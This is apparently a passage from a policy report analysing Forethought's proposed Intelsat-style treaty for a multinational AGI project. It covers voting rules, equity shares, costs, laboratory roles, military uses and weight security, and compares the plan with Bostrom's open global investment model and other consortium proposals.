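The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This is meant to put the project far enough ahead of any rival that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion for their 15 per cent. If countries in good standing receive their equity free, the holders of the other 90 per cent would have to cover the whole cost, and the eight would pay about $167 billion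 and the United States $578 billion.

Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The draft does not specify how the eight founders would divide their 15 per cent. Equal shares would give each founder 1.875 per cent and therefore a seat, but shares based on the size of their economies would leave New Zealand far below 1 per cent. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9 per cent as a country in good standing, and would need to buy shares to be sure of a seat. Intelsat let small members pool their shares to qualify for a seat, but the draft has no such rule.

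Like the 1964 agreement, the treaty is meant to be temporary. Governments would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI being developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner, and a committee of experts could decide whether AGI had arrived. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline. In the 1960s the interim terms continued, which favoured the United States.

### Testing the two-thirds rule

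Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If every shareholder voted, the United States would need another 14.67 percentage points. The other founders have 15 between them, so all nine founders together would have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If one of the other founders with a typical share refused, the United States would have to find votes outside the founding group.

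That constraint could weaken because some of the equity carries no votes. Companies and individuals can buy any of the 23 points of equity for sale, but their shares are non-voting. If the project counts only voting equity, each share they buy increases the American percentage of the vote. Once they hold 22 points, the American 52 points are exactly two thirds of the 78 that carry votes.

The result also depends on whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that countries outside the project would receive profits but no votes. The table shows both cases and, for simplicity, treats the 10 points as a single block.

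| Who has bought the 23 points | American vote if the 10 points count, per cent | American vote if they do not, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody yet | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Countries, all 23 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| Countries 12, companies 11 | 58.4 | 65.8 |
| Countries 1, companies 22 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Companies, all 23 | 67.5 | 77.6 |

Because the shares go on sale in stages, the United States would hold more than two thirds of the votes at the start, when the project makes its first choices about contractors and safety rules. Its share would fall below two thirds only after other countries had bought more than 1 percentage point of the equity, or more than 11 points if the good-standing equity carries no votes.

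The draft could instead require two thirds of all equity, including the shares that cannot vote. Company purchases would then strengthen countries voting against the United States, rather than the United States itself. If companies held all 23 points, a major decision would need 66.67 of the remaining 77 votes, so countries with just over 10 points could block it. The draft could resolve this ambiguity by specifying which total to use.

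Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second test that would largely close the gap. At least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree, with each counted equally. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The four chip-producing founders could do so together, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the voting clause of the draft treaty omits this test and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

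This is probably an oversight, as Forethought published the note as work in progress and warned that its specifics were almost certainly wrong. It would matter a great deal in a signed treaty, because the draft counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions. A United States with two thirds of the votes could rewrite every other rule, including the one that limits its share.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Forethought also posted the note, called the plan a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes", saying those countries would have 67 per cent. That figure is the total for all nine founders. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5 per cent, and under the summary's rule they would also be one founder short. Under the treaty clause, however, they would reach two thirds once companies held about 11 points. The reader was right that the United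 States could decide most things alone.

The interim Intelsat agreement used a safer formula. Important decisions required at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, so the United States always needed partners, however large its share became. Under the same rule in the AGI treaty, the largest shareholder would always need partners, whoever it was.

Intelsat's list of important decisions was also broader, because it included budgets, large contracts and prices. The AGI draft requires a two-thirds majority to choose the developer, limit the AI's values and behaviour, deploy a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), judge whether a country is in good standing, and decide a few other matters. Starting a training run does not require two thirds, although setting the project's general safety policy would. The United States could therefore decide with a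 bare majority of votes to build a more powerful model within that policy, and the allies would have a say in whether to deploy it.

Forethought also proposes technical safeguards in case the United States takes over the project after AGI is built. Half of the computing would be outside the United States. If the technology permits, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that nobody could unlock the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits a key so that any six of nine pieces can rebuild it and five reveal nothing. This would partly enforce a requirement for the founders' consent, which the voting clause lacks.

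Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this, and gives an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

### A fixed 52 per cent

The American share of Intelsat fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to 19 per cent in 1996. After 1973, votes moved away from the United States because they were tied to use of the system. The draft plan takes its name from Intelsat but omits this link. Newcomers would buy shares from a reserved block, so the American share of the equity would stay at 52 per cent until governments agreed on new terms.

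If the United States came to account for 30 per cent of members' spending on the project's models, Intelsat's 1973 formula would cut its investment share from 52 to 30 per cent. It would have to sell the 22 points at the depreciated cost of the assets. If that cost were $1 trillion in total, the United States would receive $220 billion, even if investors would have paid several times as much for a stake in AGI. No American government is likely to sign a treaty with that rule, and Forethought gave the United States a majority because it thought the plan would otherwise be politically impossible.

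There is also an argument of principle for fixed votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the idea that the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it amounts to a world government. If votes followed population, a country could then seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Votes based on use have a similar weakness, because a member with enough data centres could run millions of AI programs to raise its share. Telephone traffic was harder to inflate because people had to make the calls.

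Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time, and proposes renegotiating them with advice from AGI. The smaller founders would therefore depend on a future negotiation for the adjustment that Intelsat's members received automatically every March. In that negotiation they would face a country with an ordinary majority and at least a veto over amendments, much as the Europeans did in 1969.

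### Why the United States might agree

The plan relies on a group of allied democracies forming a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. This would give them more bargaining power than separate talks, and the Europeans negotiated with the Americans as a bloc in 1964 for the same reason. After reaching an agreement with the United States, the coalition would invite other countries to join.

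Forethought lists what the coalition could offer: money, researchers, and guaranteed supplies of chips and chip-making machines. It also lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding those machines or selling them to China, banning their citizens from working on American AI, closing their markets, or starting a rival project. The most extreme are cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Forethought recognises that many of these threats look implausible today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed that whoever built AGI first could leave them powerless.

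How far the allies would go depends on what political leaders believe. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, the main attraction is sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI), they would accept much larger costs and the allies' threats would be more credible. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something on the scale of electricity. This is a serious weakness because the plan depends on political will.

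The note's author has also become less sure that a joint project is desirable. The author now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes using companies instead of a treaty organisation. One or more AI companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments and even rivals such as China, and would operate under the host government's safety rules. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the present situation but does not claim great confidence in it.

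In one illustration, a single American company sells three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares for a few key parties. Any one country might be limited to 20 per cent. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise more credible, some of the company's data centres would be abroad, and those in America might need regular signed messages from a minimum number of countries to keep running.

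Bostrom makes four arguments against an Intelsat for AGI:

- Private owners, including wealthy and politically connected Americans, would defend the company against seizure because their own money was at stake.
- Company law already exists and courts enforce it, while a new treaty would take longer to negotiate and have no record of working.
- Existing AI companies would rather run their own projects than do contract work for an international body.
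- Investors would pay, so governments would not have to find the enormous sums required.

The last argument is strong if Forethought's cost estimate is roughly right. Few parliaments would readily approve their share of $150 billion for a single training run in which another country holds the majority.

For the second argument, Bostrom compares American treaties with American property law. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop the bomb again at its own expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law, leaving the other side without a remedy in American courts. But a foreign shareholder can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property.

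But compensation would replace a government's money, not its control over AGI. Bostrom cites the example of the Sioux. The United States seized their land in the Black Hills in the 1870s, in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million. They have refused the money ever since because they want the land. A government that bought shares to have a say over AGI might also find money an inadequate substitute.

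Bostrom also compares how widely each arrangement would spread ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else scores about 0.96. Open investment would therefore spread ownership more equally than an American national project, but Bostrom does not score an Intelsat for AGI. If each government's equity counts as belonging equally to its citizens, Forethought's division would score roughly 0.6 if other governments bought the shares for sale and spread them evenly, and about 0.86 if a few rich investors bought them all. By this measure, the treaty project would be more equal than open investment in either case.

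Bostrom concedes that the Intelsat model has some advantages. Countries might consider an official partnership more legitimate than a foreign company, and they could avoid American tax on their share of the profits.

Readers raised other objections. One reader argued that open investment would richly reward founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well below confiscatory levels. Another pointed out that the people who control a company can use its AI for their own ends at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials abuse their positions too, and that under open investment both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous step. A third doubted that investors could trust property rights in China. Bostrom accepted that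 this made a Chinese version less likely, but not that it made one less desirable.

Forethought's concern about world government leads it to the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. It argues that company boards were not designed to exercise political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the board. It also expects that if a private project became powerful enough, the host government would take it over in haste and without foreign partners. Both plans depend on American restraint. Bostrom relies on courts and influential shareholders to secure it, while Forethought relies on votes, encryption and data centres abroad.

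### Partnerships with and without the United States

Other proposals mention Intelsat only briefly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies, and names Intelsat as one analogy. Its main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partner countries. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. The tiers reward contributors without giving them a precise share of the votes, but offer less protection to a partner that disagrees with the leader.

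Belfield ranks such a partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. Belfield also thinks allies could threaten to build a competing project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, but would much prefer to join an American one, partly because some depend on the United States for defence.

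*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for mid-sized powers to build that competing project. It lists Intelsat, CERN and Airbus among its precedents but does not propose a voting rule. Members could contribute money, computing, data or researchers, and would receive access to the models in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would have enough independence to act quickly.

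Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European centres would add more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, bringing the group to around half of the 2025 American total. Abecassis and colleagues still argue that good research can partly make up for smaller budgets, and that even a project slightly behind the leaders would give its members bargaining power. Such a project would also make the threats Forethought lists more believable.

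Some allies may prefer to bargain for access instead. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht recommends that countries secure access deals and make the American AI industry depend on them in turn. Leicht warns that this will not always work, because an unpredictable American executive increasingly controls the most capable AI.

AI companies have shown more interest in joint oversight than in joint ownership. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Forethought would also invite China, but as an investor. Its draft doesn't limit how much of the 23 per cent one country may buy, so China could in principle gain more votes than the eight smaller founders combined.

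## Which parts of the precedent fit a frontier AI consortium

Forethought's 2025 report lists four differences between satellites and AGI. AGI could be worth far more, it has more important military uses, governments have had less to do with building it, and the United States depends more on allies to build it. Forethought concludes that none of these differences undermines the Intelsat model and that some make it more suitable. The comparison has become harder since then, because the American government has used export controls to take a leading AI model off the market and one AI company has committed to spending $895 billion.

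### Metering AI use

Like Intelsat, AI companies charge for use, usually by the token, a piece of text a few characters long that a model reads or writes. A consortium could total each member's bills from September to February and reset investment shares every March, as Intelsat did.

Suppose a consortium has four members and charges them $30 billion in the first half-year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earned about that much in the second and third quarters of 2026 ($11.6 billion and $17 billion), according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose also that a year later the half-yearly charges have doubled to $60 billion, growing fastest in Japan.

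| | Charges, first reset | Share, per cent | Charges, second reset | Share, per cent | Share if the US gets a 20 per cent discount | Share if $15 billion of US in-house use counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $18 billion | 60 | $30 billion | 50 | 44.4 | 60 |
| Japan | $4.5 billion | 15 | $15 billion | 25 | 27.8 | 20 |
| Germany | $4.5 billion | 15 | $9 billion | 15 | 16.7 | 12 |
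| United Kingdom | $3 billion | 10 | $6 billion | 10 | 11.1 | 8 |

American use grew by two thirds, but the American share fell by ten percentage points. If the consortium's assets had a book value of $200 billion, Japan would owe the United States $20 billion for those points, in addition to its bills.

The discount column shows why prices have to be uniform. If American customers negotiated a 20 per cent discount, they would lose another 5.6 points without using the models any less. Intelsat charged uniform rates, but AI companies do not. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

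A consortium could ban discounts or count units of use instead of dollars. Counting tokens would give a cheap, simple model the same weight as the most capable one. Counting the computing operations behind each answer would be better, although a member that switched to a more efficient model would lose votes. Intelsat's Board also had to choose units for telephone, television and other services, so this problem looks manageable.

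In-house use is harder to deal with. An AI laboratory can use its own models, without being billed, to help design the next ones, whereas telephone calls did not help anyone design the next satellite. In the last column, American laboratories do $15 billion worth of this work, and counting it restores the whole American share. The other members would object that the United States was earning votes by extending its lead.

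In Intelsat, domestic calls raised a member's investment share but not its vote, and a consortium could treat in-house research the same way. The United States would then pay for the computing its laboratories used without gaining control through that use. Inspectors would have to measure the work inside the laboratories, which is much more intrusive than reading an invoice.

A government could also buy votes by paying for use it did not need. At the second reset, another $4.3 billion of charges would raise Japan's share from 25 to 30 per cent. Inmarsat's rules would have slowed this, because no single recalculation could raise a share by more than half its initial size. Under that limit, Japan's share could not have passed 22.5 per cent at the second reset, however much it spent.

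A more basic objection to rewarding use with votes is that a country that restricted AI because it thought the models were dangerous would lose votes on whether to release the next one. Intelsat didn't have this problem because countries didn't limit their calls for safety reasons. A consortium could address it by giving each founder one vote on safety decisions and using the usage-based shares only for budgets and prices.

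If the consortium also copied Intelsat's 40 per cent cap, the American vote would be 40 per cent in every case in the table. Arguments over metering would then be about how much the United States paid and how the other members ranked against each other.

### Would a leading country accept dilution?

According to Forethought, the United States agreed in 1964 to renegotiate its majority partly because the decisions it cared about, particularly the type of satellite, would be made early. A leader in AI that expects its advantage to grow has less reason to agree to a similar renegotiation.

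Even if the United States accepts the trade, later dilution will matter little if most of the important decisions come first. Suppose the leading country has 60 per cent of the votes for five years and 30 per cent afterwards. If a tenth of the important decisions fall in the first five years, its average share of the vote across all of them is 33 per cent. If nine tenths fall in that period, its average share is 57 per cent. A leader that expects early control to be decisive gives up little by promising dilution, so its partners should place little value on the promise.

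Telephone service was probably closer to the first case, because Intelsat kept buying satellites and setting prices for decades. AGI could be closer to the second if AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly. Partners in an AI consortium should therefore care more about the 1964 rule, which required the United States to win 12.5 votes from other members for important decisions, than about the 1973 formula. A veto over the first deployments would matter more to them than a larger share ten years later.

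A country with a growing lead in AI would also have less reason to make concessions in a renegotiation. The United States made concessions after 1969 largely because it wanted more countries to join, but the leader in AI might not care who joined. An automatic formula would help, since it would not depend on the leader's goodwill at a later conference. But the leader could still leave the consortium, and it might lose little by leaving if the data centres and researchers were on its territory.

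Forethought points out that agreement is easier when even a small fraction of the benefits is worth a great deal. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. The argument is good when applied to money, since a finance ministry might be delighted with a tenth of the profits from AGI. It is weaker when applied to control, because a larger market does not create more votes to share out, and the leader may value control more than anything it could buy with the profits.

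Some Americans might want foreign partners as a check on their own government, which Forethought lists among the reasons for the United States to join. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president with sole control over releases could give only one political party early access to a new model. A requirement for allied consent could make that harder, but the president would have to negotiate a treaty that reduces his or her own power.

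### Laboratories as Signatories, contractors or rivals

In 1964 the American government had a monopoly on the rockets that launched satellites, and Congress had created COMSAT to join an international system. AI companies already own the leading models and employ the people who know how to build them, so an AI consortium would have to bargain with these companies or coerce them.

**Signatories.** A laboratory could invest and vote for its country, as COMSAT did for the United States. But each Intelsat member had one Signatory, and the United States has several leading laboratories. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Choosing one would give it an enormous advantage over the others. The laboratories could instead own a new company together, as the telephone carriers owned half of COMSAT, but they would have to share secrets with their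 closest competitors.

The American government would also want to instruct its Signatory, and a laboratory in that role might refuse. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a dispute that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces to Anthropic's insistence on safeguards for military uses of Claude. An Intelsat member could replace its Signatory, but replacing a laboratory would not give the government the laboratory's models or staff.

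Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire laboratories to do the work. If the laboratories have no votes, this avoids the conflict COMSAT had in both voting on contracts and carrying them out. But the laboratories would face harsher terms than Intelsat's contractors, who kept ownership of their inventions and gave the members a right to use them. Under the draft, the project would own the models and all other intellectual property from its work.

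Intelsat's rule on technology that a contractor already owned would also be difficult to adopt. The Operating Agreement attached to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* required Intelsat to secure rights to older inventions that a contractor used in its work, on fair terms and to the extent that members needed them to use the new inventions from that work. A laboratory's older inventions would include the training methods behind its current products, and firms in other member countries could ask for them. A company earning $17 billion a quarter is unlikely to accept this for an ordinary contract, so the consortium would probably have to drop the rule.

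**Rivals.** A laboratory that rejected both roles would want to carry on alone, and the draft treaty would forbid it to train the largest models without permission. In March 2025 it was fair to doubt that governments knew enough about AI to enforce such a ban. The American government has become much more involved since then:

- On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on frontier AI which stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.
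- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- On 8 July the press reported that the government had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, which sets out this sequence, calls the result licensing in all but name. So does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which says its author predicted this when Trump signed the order. The government finished a framework for these releases in August but refused to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, noted that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

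COMSAT could not pay for a new satellite until the FCC approved it, and an American laboratory might similarly be unable to deliver a model to a consortium until US officials allowed it. Even if the treaty promised access, a domestic regulator applying secret rules could delay or prevent it. An allied government would need to know how the consortium would handle this risk before it invested anything.

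These powers still give the government less than it had in 1964. It can stop a company from releasing a model, but it cannot use these powers to train one. If a laboratory disliked a treaty, it could slow its work, or its best researchers could leave. Making the laboratories contractors with non-voting shares looks like the most workable arrangement, because they would profit from the project without choosing its direction. The consortium would have to pay for their cooperation, and Intelsat never had to pay a comparable price.

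### The cost of a seat

In 1973 Intelsat's treaty limited its members' capital at risk to $500 million, including money still owed on contracts. American consumer prices are now between seven and eight times as high, so the same limit would be a little under $4 billion today. Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is well over 200 times Intelsat's inflation-adjusted limit.

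The two figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic's commitments include leases and purchases of computing that it will use up in running its business, while Intelsat paid its running costs from charges. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that $213.8 billion of the total depends on contractual conditions or can be cancelled, and that some payments run until 2045. Without that $213.8 billion, the total is still about 180 times Intelsat's limit. The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

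Small countries could not join on Intelsat's terms at this scale. The minimum share of 0.05 per cent put $250,000 at risk in 1973, and the same fraction of Anthropic's commitments is about $448 million. The consortium could abolish the minimum or give poor countries free shares, as Forethought's draft proposes, but other members would then have to pay more.

The speed of AI spending would also strain Intelsat's procedures. Raising the capital limit by more than a tenth required approval from the Meeting of Signatories, which normally met once a year. Anthropic's operating expenses rose 65 per cent in a single quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. A consortium competing with companies like this would need a much higher limit from the start, and its smaller members would have to give up much of their control over spending.

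For now, money is probably one of the weaker things that allied governments can offer a frontier AI consortium. Supporters of a joint project often say that high costs make sharing them attractive, but this was not true in the early years of Intelsat, when COMSAT had raised enough money to pay for the whole system, and it may not be true of AI yet. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, nearly as much as the $150 billion that eight allied governments might owe for their 15 per cent of a trillion-dollar training run.

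The argument would become stronger if investors lost confidence. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. Governments could commit to buying chips years in advance and approve power plants and building sites, as Forethought suggests. Allied governments may therefore have more to gain by offering electricity, land and guaranteed orders than by offering capital.

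### Military uses

Intelsat excluded most military uses. Its treaty barred specialised services "for military purposes" and did not apply to satellites that a country built solely for national security. Armies built their own systems alongside Intelsat's commercial one. Forethought notes that American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems.

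AI is harder to divide in this way. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at hacking led to the American order on frontier models. Forethought expects AGI to also help with intelligence analysis, military research and drone control.

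Copying Intelsat's exemption for national security would defeat the purpose of an AI consortium agreement. Separate military satellites took little business from Intelsat, but a separate military AGI would be a complete rival to the consortium's model, and the member that built it could use it for anything. Forethought's draft contains no exemption from its limit on training. This is consistent with the draft's aims, but it would be very hard to get the American military to accept it.

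Two approaches are more promising. One is to admit only countries that already share secrets, such as the Five Eyes, which Forethought puts at the centre of its proposed founding group for this reason. The other is to let members adapt the consortium's model for defence inside a monitored data centre, without giving them a copy. Forethought hopes that AI might make such monitoring reliable. Until someone shows that it does, members would have to trust each other far more than Intelsat's members did.

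### Spreading dangerous technology

Intelsat could safely share inventions among its members because a design was of little use without factories and engineers. But anyone with enough computers can run an AI model once they obtain its weights. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public.

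More members would mean more places from which the model's weights could be stolen. Suppose each of nine founders keeps a full copy and has a 2 per cent chance each year of having it stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 17 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for a single owner. This is the best reason to doubt that a joint project could be as secure as a national one.

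Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders would make theft much harder. If each piece carries the same 2 per cent risk, the chance that thieves get the six pieces needed to unlock the weights in one year is about one in 200 million. The real risk would be greater, since the founders would probably use similar software, and one flaw could expose them all.

Splitting the weights also protects them only in storage, because a data centre has to assemble them, or at least a working version of them, before it can run the model. Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing would be outside the United States, so several countries would host running copies. The consortium would have to choose between fewer sites, which are easier to guard, and more sites, which make it harder for one country to seize the project.

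A consortium should copy Intelsat's rules on access to the service but not its rules on sharing inventions. A country could make satellite calls through Intelsat without owning a rocket or knowing how to build a satellite. A consortium could likewise sell access to its models while keeping the weights and training methods to itself. European advocates of a joint laboratory have a similar idea. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes membership levels that would protect sensitive technology as more countries join.

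Selling access would leave outsiders dependent on the owners, as the American government's order on Fable showed in June 2026. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the order a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". Leicht thinks the government barely considered the effect on its allies, because it was worried about cybersecurity at home and export controls were its fastest tool. A consortium member would want a guarantee against this. The strongest one available would be to run copies of the model on its own soil, but that would bring back the risk of theft.

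### What allies could do instead

The United States could build satellites without foreign technology, but it cannot yet build the most advanced AI without it. It relies on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and chip factories rely on machines from ASML in the Netherlands that they cannot currently replace. In this respect, allied governments have a better bargaining position than the Europeans had with Intelsat. Forethought adds that this could also make talks take longer, because stronger partners can hold out.

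Countries in the chip supply chain may not keep their leverage. A satellite was useless to a country without a ground station, however many satellites the Americans had launched. Chips keep working after delivery, so a boycott would slow the growth of American computing but not shut down existing capacity. Forethought accepts that the advantage could disappear once the United States had enough chips to build AGI, or its own industry to make them. Taiwan also relies on American support for its defence. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, the Netherlands would have the most leverage, and it would need to use it early.

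Countries could also build a rival system. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a deal between Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, a state-led programme in South Korea, and heavy investment in the United Arab Emirates. But in September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argued that such countries cannot match the United States or China in every part of the industry and should not try to be self-sufficient. Europe was in a similar position with satellites in 1964.

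Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries specialise in reliable AI. They argue that valuable industries will not depend on AI until they can trust and control it, and that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply such AI. A project with this aim could be useful without the most powerful model, so it could give its members a real alternative sooner than a race for AGI would.

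China already offers a more serious alternative than Intersputnik was. Chinese developers publish capable models whose weights anyone can download, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as using them to court the rest of the world. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it regardless of what Washington or Beijing decides. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releases could help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

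Lipscy's argument about Intelsat suggests that free alternatives should win the allies better terms, but they also weaken the consortium the allies would be joining. Forethought's draft offers cheap access to the project's models to countries that stay out of the race, and threatens to cut other countries off from AI trade. Both are weaker incentives when a fairly good model is free. A consortium could stay attractive only by keeping well ahead of the free models or by bringing China in.

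In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither statement mentions shared ownership, joint research or votes.

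The Soviet Union joined Inmarsat when its fleet entitled it to a large share, so a rival power can accept weighted voting if the weights suit it. China would presumably expect a share close to the American one, and Forethought's draft would not give it that. The United States may also find it more convenient to negotiate with China directly. If it can reduce the danger of a race that way, it has less reason to give votes to Britain, Japan or the Netherlands.
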